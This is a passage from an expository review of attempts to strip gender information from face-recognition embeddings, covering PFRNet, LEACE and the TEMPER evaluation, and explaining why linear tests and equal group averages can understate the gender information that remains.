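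The first result is good evidence that the gender part affects how the rebuilt embedding represents gender, because only that part changed. Križaj and colleagues take the second result as a sign that the identity part contains little or no gender information. But PFRNet's training makes the average identity parts of women and men nearly equal, so replacing one average with the other should change little even if individual identity parts still reveal gender.

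Information about sex can survive in the identity part. Suppose this part consists of two numbers, which are equally often (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for women, and equally often (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for men. Each number averages 0 in both groups, and its square is always 1, so the loss detects no difference. A logistic regression fitted to the two numbers would predict sex no better than guessing, even though their product is always 1 for women and −1 for men.

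The androgynous faces are a more relevant test because they combine each person's own identity part with a neutral gender part. If women's faces had still looked more female than men's, the identity part would clearly have contained gender information. Their androgynous appearance does not prove that it contained none, because the network that rebuilds the embedding may have learned to take gender from the gender part and ignore traces of it elsewhere. The image decoder can also lose information.

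### Testing whether gender is gone

Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPER*, tested removal methods more strictly. They trained four kinds of classifier on the edited embeddings and reported the highest balanced accuracy that any of them achieved on new people. Without removal, the highest balanced accuracy for gender was 96.0%, and the ArcFace model accepted 97.6% of same-person pairs at a false accept rate of 0.1%.

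They rebuilt PFRNet from its description and varied the weight on matching the two groups' averages. Whenever gender-prediction accuracy fell below 92%, the system accepted fewer than 0.1% of same-person pairs. At the highest weight, gender was unpredictable only because everyone's embeddings had become nearly identical, which removed almost all other information too. The rebuilt version used a different recognition model and training set, so these results do not show that Bortolato and colleagues' original network failed in the same way.

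Another method, LEACE, removes the information that linear classifiers can use. Afterwards, a linear classifier predicted gender with 48.0% accuracy, but a nonlinear network still reached 96.0%, so a linear test can be misleading about whether an embedding still encodes gender.

Gender accuracy can also fall because an edit discards information in general. When Öztürk and colleagues kept only the 22 directions in which embeddings varied most, without using gender labels, gender accuracy fell to 58.4% and the true accept rate to 82.3%. Their own method, which uses gender labels, had a similar true accept rate (82.4%) but reduced gender accuracy to at most 52.5%.

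Even 50% would not prove that the information was gone, because another predictor might still find it. Öztürk and colleagues also point out that any method that removes gender completely must reduce recognition ability to some extent, because a template that is enough to identify a person whose gender is known also reveals that person's gender.
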